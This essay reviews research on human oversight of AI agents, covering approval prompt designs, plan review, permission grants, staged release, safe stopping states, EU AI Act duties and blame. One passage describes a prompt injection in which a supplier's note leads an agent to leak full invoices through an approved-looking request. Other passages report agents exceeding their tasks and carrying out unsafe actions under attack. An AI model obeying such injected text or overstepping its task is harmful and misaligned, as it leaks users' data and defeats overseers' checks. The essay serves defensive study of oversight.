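Displaying the machine's confidence can also help. In a study published in 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 flight instructors use an aid that diagnosed ice on a simulated aircraft. Those who saw the aid's confidence updated during the flight had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse their response when the aid was wrong. But a confidence display helps only if confidence falls when the machine is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found no sign that language models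 were improving at this in their general-assistant tests.

### Trials with software agents

Explanations can also reassure supervisors when the agent's answer is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in that study caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap.

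The researchers then built an interface around the list that linked each requirement to its evidence. Participants who found an error did so in about 230 seconds, compared with 271 using the ordinary display. But overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The interface marked requirements with green ticks based on the agent's own account, so a tick could be wrong. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but the higher confidence in wrong answers is good reason for caution.

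In a larger trial, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what an approval prompt should display. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

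The 80 participants each made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
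| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display showed the reviewer, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but left them to judge whether that broke the original instruction. Reviewers using it were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than just refusing more requests overall. Their d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the short description.

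Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether organising those facts around the consequence helped further. Unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with that organisation than without it, after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The summary did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

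With the consequence display, people stopped 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests than with the short description, but they also blocked about 6 more of every 100 safe ones. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe in ordinary use and people behaved the same way, they would refuse about 190 more safe requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. They would also spend 17 seconds longer on every request. The extra time and refusals may be worthwhile when an agent is about to send confidential files, but not when it is about to rename a file.

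### Fewer and larger decisions

Users will not read even a good display carefully hundreds of times a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 partly to problems with user review. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these cases, and the approval prompt had lacked enough information in 31. A request to run a setup script can look routine even though approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

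People can approve a plan for the whole job instead of each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. They probably examine plans more carefully, but these figures don't show that plan review catches more harm.

People reject plans for many harmless reasons, such as preferring another approach or remembering something they forgot to ask for. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have caused damage, or how many of the accepted ones did. The rejection rates, 39% for plans and 3% for permission requests, also aren't directly comparable, because a job can have one plan but many requests. If an agent presents one plan and then asks permission 20 times, users reject an average of 0.6 requests per job, compared with 0.39 plans. Above 13 requests per plan, users reject more actions than plans. An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out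 a good plan.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to a fair test, in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. Of the people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one.

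Letting people edit plans reduced the plans' average quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Participants slightly improved one of the flawed plans but made all three of the good ones worse. Taking part in planning or execution also made the work more demanding.

Two of the tasks show why each kind of review misses errors. In one, the plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then left out a transaction. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% did with editing. In the other, the plan was correct but the agent often picked the wrong travel itinerary. Only 3% of people who reviewed just the plan got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could correct each step. In both tasks, most results were still wrong with either kind of review.

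Replacing every action prompt with plan approval would therefore be a mistake. A supervisor could approve the plan, let routine actions proceed, and separately approve the few that would be hard to undo. To test whether this catches more harm, researchers would need to plant the same dangerous steps under both arrangements and count how many of them supervisors stop.

Users can also reduce the number of prompts by granting permission in advance, but the risk depends on how much each grant allows. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 people, 13 of whom said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Its experimental system limited each "Always Allow" grant to a particular boundary, while the ordinary version allowed unlimited use of the tool. With limited grants, people could keep their habit at less risk, which seems more realistic than asking them to stop.

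### Limiting the damage

Measures that don't depend on the supervisor's attention have a large advantage. In the first example, an agent failed once in 1,000 tasks, and 0.68 failures per 1,000 tasks went unrecovered. If the supervisor noticed 80% of failures instead of 40%, that rate would fall to 0.36. If restrictions on the agent prevented half of the failures and the supervisor still noticed 40% of the rest, it would fall to 0.34. Doubling a person's detection rate is hard, but removing an agent's permission to delete a database may take a few minutes.

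Permissions have to match what the agent can actually do. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking them. Many of those rules allow anything run through Python or Node.js, which in practice permits almost any command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed environment, protect users only if someone has configured them correctly.

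Correct permissions do not stop an agent from exceeding its task. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside their permitted folder but did more there than anyone had asked. Automatically checking individual actions can catch some of this. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitoring software to block actions, two small open models carried out 6 and 7 unsafe actions in 120 attacks each, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate jobs.

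Staged release limits how many people a failure can affect. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows customers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Sending it to a small group first would have revealed the fault with far fewer crashes.

Staging works less well for rare faults. Consider a hypothetical online shop that takes 10,000 orders a day, where an agent's change corrupts 1 order in 1,000. If the shop tries the change on 1% of orders, the trial must run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of producing even one corrupted order. Using 10% of orders shortens this to three days, but a more common fault would then affect ten times as many customers each day. Someone also has to notice the corrupted order.

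Regularly restoring a backup and comparing it with the original would reveal whether the backup works. This takes some staff time and a spare server. In January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab accidentally deleted data from its main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* explains that its regular backups had been failing because of a version mismatch, and that the mail system had rejected the warning emails. The company recovered because an engineer happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier.

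*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Supervisors could then save their attention for actions that can't be. The prompt must be accurate for the route the agent is using, since the deletion at PocketOS would have been reversible if it had been made through the web dashboard.

### When stopping is dangerous

A safe stopping state is one in which a system can remain without anyone acting. A coding agent that has edited only a draft can stop at any time, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami cut the power for cooling, and three of them melted down.

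An autonomous system can sometimes cause harm by moving to its usual stopping state. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to clear the lane by pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. Waymo's stalled cars showed that staying put can also cause problems. Moving out of traffic is normally safer, but whether it is safer in a particular case depends on facts that the car may have wrong.

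Software can also stop at a bad point. If a supervisor interrupts a database migration halfway, some customers may be in the new system and some in the old, with orders arriving in both. Engineers can prevent this by grouping changes into a transaction, which the database either completes in full or cancels. For longer jobs, they can define checkpoints where stopping is safe. A stop command might then mean finishing the current step, undoing it or freezing immediately, and the supervisor needs to know which before an emergency. Every stage of the job needs extra design work, and a general-purpose agent may add stages that nobody planned for.

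### The recommendations in *The Oversight Fallacy*

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) argues that supervisors need knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. Companies mostly provide the chance to intervene, often as an approval prompt, because the other three are harder to design for.

In fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the team discovered the mistake only by reviewing the agent's method.

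Passi and Singh recommend that companies building agents let users click on part of a result to see the steps and reasoning behind it. They also want clearer controls for limiting agents in advance, with guidance on what each control does, and displays that select information to suit the task and the user. Before adopting a system, organisations using agents should secure access to incident records and the right to an independent review. They should give supervisors time, training and authority, including the authority to halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that it repeat the work. Teams and the organisation should have their own review procedures, so that oversight doesn't depend only on individual users.

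These proposals are reasonable, but Passi and Singh did not test them. The clickable result resembles the linked interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried, which hardly improved accuracy and made people more confident in wrong answers. The proposals on time and authority seem safer, since a supervisor who isn't allowed to stop an agent cannot correct its failures, however well they understand it. They are also expensive, because the company loses some of the labour savings it wanted from the agent.

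### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

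These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. In 2026 the EU agreed amendments that postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Cars and aircraft come under separate legislation, and a coding agent working on an ordinary website would not normally count as high-risk.

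Under Article 14, oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article sets no maximum miss rate, no minimum review time and no limit on how many systems one person may supervise. A company could therefore provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether its supervisors catch failures. In the experiment with two-person crews, such a warning did not help participants notice what the aid had missed.

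The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate checks are important because a second person who knows the first one's answer adds much less protection.

Other fields do set measurable standards. American nuclear operators need a licence and must pass an operating test every year. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a normal takeover request before the car begins an emergency stop. California sets a 30-second limit for answering emergency officials, and European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. These rules cover competence, response times and working hours, but none sets the share of an agent's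 failures that a supervisor must catch in ordinary work. Regulators could set such a standard using planted faults, though companies would have an incentive to plant easy ones.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who supervise automated systems can be blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the supervisor absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main cases were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447, in which public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes over the systems that had confused them.

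*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 12 articles about safety-critical systems, argues that oversight requires operators to be able to change what a system is doing as well as see it. Operators remain responsible for the outcome even as their involvement and understanding shrink.

The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's argument. Uber had removed the second operator, but only the remaining one faced criminal charges. But she had a working brake pedal, which gave her more control than the analogy suggests, and she was looking at her phone. A clearer example of Elish's argument is a developer who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day on a screen that doesn't show what the approval will do.

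There is still a good case for naming a responsible person. If everyone is responsible for an agent, each person may assume someone else is checking it and may not feel entitled to stop it. Accountability can also improve checking. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

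Those students already had reliable instruments they could check, and being accountable gave them a reason to do so. Accountability cannot help someone who lacks the means to check. An organisation should therefore name someone who can change the agent's permissions, the number of agents each supervisor covers and the time available for review. At Uber, that would have been someone with the authority to keep a second person in the car.
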